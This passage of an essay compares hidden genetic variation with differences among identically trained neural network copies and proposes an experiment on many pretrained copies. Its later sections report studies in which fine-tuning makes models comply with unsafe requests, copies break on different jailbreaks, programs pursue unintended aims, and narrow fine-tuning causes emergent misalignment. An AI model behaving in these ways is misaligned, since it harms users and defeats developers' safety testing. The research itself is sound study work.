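| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
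| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation increased the standard deviation in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies more than twentyfold. The lower average cannot explain this, because equally good copies making independent errors on 50,000 test photographs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. A copy's accuracy on standard photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on altered ones.

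However, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, and unusual settings lowered it by 50 points while increasing the spread only slightly. As with the moths at 18°C, the average can change a lot without revealing much variation.

A limited test can also make copies look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT. Across copies of the smaller version, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences was only 0.21. The remaining variation came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger version, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Researchers who compare trained copies therefore need to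 subtract the noise from the test, as biologists subtract measurement error when they estimate asymmetry.

### Whether newer models still differ

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found large hidden differences in a small, artificial setting. They pretrained 278 copies of a language model on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The copies' final errors on this task were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each copy to calculate angles between lines joining four cities, using only sets of cities entirely inside or entirely outside the Americas.

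The median copy answered 89% of new questions of the same kind correctly. On questions that mixed the two regions, the copies' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and their pretraining errors accounted for only 17% of this variation. The variation came from the internal map of the cities that each copy had formed. In a related experiment, giving the network the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while giving it shuffled coordinates had no effect.

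The amount of relevant training matters too. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a language model with half a billion weights, replaced some of its weights with random numbers in 80 different ways, and retrained each copy on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into a group that still failed and a group that scored at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies were in the second group.

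The copies therefore differed most at an intermediate level of exposure. Hidden genetic variation can show the same pattern, because a gene that is almost never expressed may decay in every individual. A model with three times as many weights succeeded consistently at 10%, which fits Frank's prediction about size.

Other evidence suggests that copies are usually much alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million weights and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. But copies that train consistently and have similar average scores may still differ in particular abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which studied models from the same family, found that some abilities appear suddenly and at random points in training.

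Differences between models also persist after safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that a model's individual pretraining run affects which harmful requests it refuses much more than the source of its pretraining data does.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closest to demonstrating a hidden difference that new conditions expose. They made six versions of one partly pretrained model that differed only in the last text they received before instruction training. For example, one version received ordinary web pages and another discussions of harmful requests. All six then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing such requests. Afterwards, the six versions scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, general ability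 and following instructions.

The researchers then trained all six to favour the better of two answers to ordinary requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version but by only 24.0 in the safety-text version. The effect almost disappeared when the final text was a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. Further training exposed the difference, much as a further mutation in a neutral network reveals what earlier mutations have changed. The experiment differs from drift, however, because the researchers chose the text that caused the difference.

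None of these studies repeated the full pretraining of a model with more than about a billion weights. Copies of the largest current models might differ less.

### One released model in place of a population

Hidden variation can help a population because some members may survive a change that kills the rest. A developer usually releases one network to all its users, so they all encounter the same weaknesses. In this respect the released network is like a clone. Differences between it and unreleased versions cannot help it adapt, but they do indicate how uncertain its behaviour is under untested conditions.

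Developers could imitate selection by training several copies and keeping the best. In Yang and Park's experiment, only 15 of the 278 copies scored 30% or more on mixed questions. At that rate, a developer who trained 20 copies would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one that scored that well. But the developer would have to test the copies on mixed questions to find it, since only two of the 27 copies with the lowest pretraining error reached that score.

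A new network that started from random weights would not inherit anything such a test revealed, but developers can copy a network exactly or fine-tune it into many related versions, which inherit much of its behaviour. Passing an ability to a separately trained network is harder. When Yang and Park trained two weak copies to match a strong copy's internal activity, accuracy on mixed questions reached 27% and 28%, but training them to match its outputs left accuracy at about 7%. Imitating a network's visible behaviour may therefore not reproduce the internal difference behind it, whereas natural selection can spread an allele once it has a visible effect.

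### Gradient descent in place of mutation and drift

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, whereas most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights at each step to reduce the error on some of the training examples. Chance still affects training through the starting weights and the order of the examples. But training has no generations of breeding in which neutral differences build up, so the theory of how hidden variation grows with time does not apply.

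The sets of equally good solutions may also have different shapes in biology and in neural networks. A population can drift through a connected neutral network one mutation at a time. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports an analysis of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, in which the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate regions of low error. Training that only reduced the error would not move a copy from one region to the other. A larger set of solutions does not necessarily make copies differ more, either. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that larger sets of equally accurate models did not consistently disagree more.

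Gradient descent may also favour the same solution in every copy, for example because it is simpler. Hidden alleles that selection has never acted on should have effects in random directions, whereas networks trained by the same method on the same data may share a weakness, as the fall in accuracy on pixelated photographs illustrates.

### Broad training, shared weights and testing

Broad pretraining leaves fewer conditions that are new to the model. In Iwasaki and colleagues' simulated gene networks, each environment added to the usual set also reduced hidden variation. But broad training does not always make copies of a model more alike. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of altered photograph, yet when the contrast changed, its copies differed from one another more than twice as much as ResNet-50's did. The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained network, so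 the experiment left out any differences that repeated pretraining would have added.

A network uses many of the same weights for common and rare tasks. As with genes that affect several traits, this could protect a rarely used ability, because training on common tasks would preserve the weights it depends on. But when a developer fine-tunes a network on a new task without including the old ones, the changes can harm an old ability that uses the same weights.

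In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on ordinary questions and answers from which safety-related material had been removed. In every case, the models then complied with more unsafe requests. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds, and in the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. A developer who tested only one copy could therefore have misjudged how much safety the fine-tuning removed.

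Developers can look for such problems before releasing a model, whereas natural selection cannot prepare a population for conditions it has not met. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure how a model behaves under specific conditions that ordinary tests do not cover. If the model fails, developers can retrain it on those conditions, but this works only for conditions they think to test.

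### Erratic failure and competent pursuit of the wrong aim

A network that fails in new conditions may give inconsistent or meaningless answers, or it may consistently follow a rule that matched the intended one only during training. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences, so a copy that scored 0% was applying the wrong rule every time.

McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the training sentences fitted two grammatical rules. In some types of network, some copies were strongly biased toward one rule and others toward the other. This resembles Waddington's disturbed tissues, which tended to switch to another recognizable type rather than an intermediate form.

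Goal misgeneralization is the same kind of failure in a system that acts. The system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an aim its designers did not intend. Suppose developers train a program to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program could learn to collect the coin or to run to the right. If the developers later move the coin, a program that learned the second aim will still avoid every obstacle but run past the coin. The theory of hidden variation suggests that copies of the program may differ in which aim they learned, but it does not explain why a network would pursue the wrong one skilfully.

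Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behaviour after training on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave harmful responses to unrelated queries. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject (medicine, finance or sport), whose responses to unrelated prompts were misaligned 27% to 35% of the time.

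If this is the release of something hidden, the evidence suggests that the release is not random. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule and did not find a clearly better-aligned version with a similar training error. Both results suggest that the existing model and the new data largely determine the outcome.

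Models differ in their susceptibility to emergent misalignment, though studies disagree about why. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and susceptibility was strongly associated with model size. Stopping fine-tuning early avoided the problem in most cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found large differences among eight models but no clear relationship with size. All eight also became less coherent, so some harmful answers may reflect erratic failure rather than an unintended aim. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and data, so it could not measure how much identically trained copies would differ.

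### An experiment on many trained copies

Two predictions about hidden genetic variation also hold for neural networks. Separately trained copies of a network that perform alike in familiar conditions can differ much more in unfamiliar ones, and their results in familiar conditions are a poor guide to which copies will do well elsewhere. The predictions that depend on breeding fail because a released network has no varied population from which selection can build an adaptation, and the differences between copies do not accumulate through generations of mutation.

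It is less clear whether networks have anything like a buffer. Training removes differences that raise the error on familiar examples and leaves the rest, much as stabilizing selection does with alleles. By Hermisson and Wagner's argument, this filtering could make copies differ more in new conditions even if no buffer had been suppressing the differences.

An experiment could test this by adapting biologists' method for studying mutation accumulation lines. Researchers would pretrain about 65 copies of a network, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the variance between copies. They would test each copy repeatedly in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, to separate real differences between copies from random variation in each copy's answers. They would then add small random changes to each copy's weights and repeat the tests. These changes would correspond to new mutations,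 because training would not have filtered them.

If the random changes had similar effects in both conditions but the trained copies still differed more in the unfamiliar one, filtering would be the better explanation. If the random changes also had larger effects in the unfamiliar condition, the network's behaviour in the familiar condition would have some protection that fails outside training. To test whether that protection developed during training, the researchers would need to compare the networks with versions from earlier in training.

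Researchers could also measure how exposure to the unfamiliar condition affects the spread by including it in none, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training data for different sets of copies. They could check whether each copy's mistakes follow a consistent rule, which would distinguish unintended aims from erratic failure. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would test Frank's prediction that larger systems are less sensitive to new conditions. Pretraining 65 copies of the largest current models would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably have to extrapolate from smaller ones.
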